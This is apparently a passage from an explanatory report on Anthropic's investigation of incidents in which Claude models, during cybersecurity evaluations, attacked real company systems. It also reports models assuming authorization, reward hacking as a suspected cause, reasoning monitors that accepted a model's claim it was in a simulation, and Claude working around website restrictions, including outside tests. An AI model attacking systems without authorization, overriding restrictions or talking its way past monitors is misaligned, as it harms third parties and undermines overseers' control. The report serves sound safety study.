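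Anthropic reached this conclusion partly by restarting the models from points in the original records and changing the evidence they saw. If a false belief had caused the behavior, correcting the belief should have stopped it. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged more risk of real harm as the evidence became clearer, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw individual pieces of the evidence, without the preceding work, were much more likely to recognize that the system was real, so the model could interpret the evidence correctly.

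Missing information explains more of Claude Opus 4.7's behavior. It correctly recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that it was allowed to attack, and it proceeded much less often when there were clues that it lacked authorization. An internal research model stopped when it realized that the systems were real, but it carried on in most reruns, so its restraint may have been luck. Hägele and colleagues describe this kind of inconsistency.

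Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have occurred if the evaluations had been isolated from the internet as intended. But in a simulated version of one scenario, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. As in the maze experiments, the harm required both the conditions and something the model had learned.

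Anthropic looked for a single root cause of the biased reasoning in training and could not identify one. The behavior appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the environments did not directly reward it. Qi and colleagues tentatively trace the incidents to reward hacking, and this finding counts somewhat against that explanation. Adding more alignment training did reduce biased reasoning in a separate test.

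The assessment also found that Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Like OpenAI's missing evaluations, this gap in testing explains why nobody had warning of the problem. Anthropic also tried out new monitors that read a model's reasoning, but these would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation.

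*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed further incidents in October 2026, in which Claude submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on websites. The company responded by cutting off live web access in its internal evaluations. It had already built a system that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Both measures should prevent harm during testing, but they don't change what the models have learned, and Southern reports that some of the incidents disclosed in October happened in Anthropic's internal use of Claude, outside any test.
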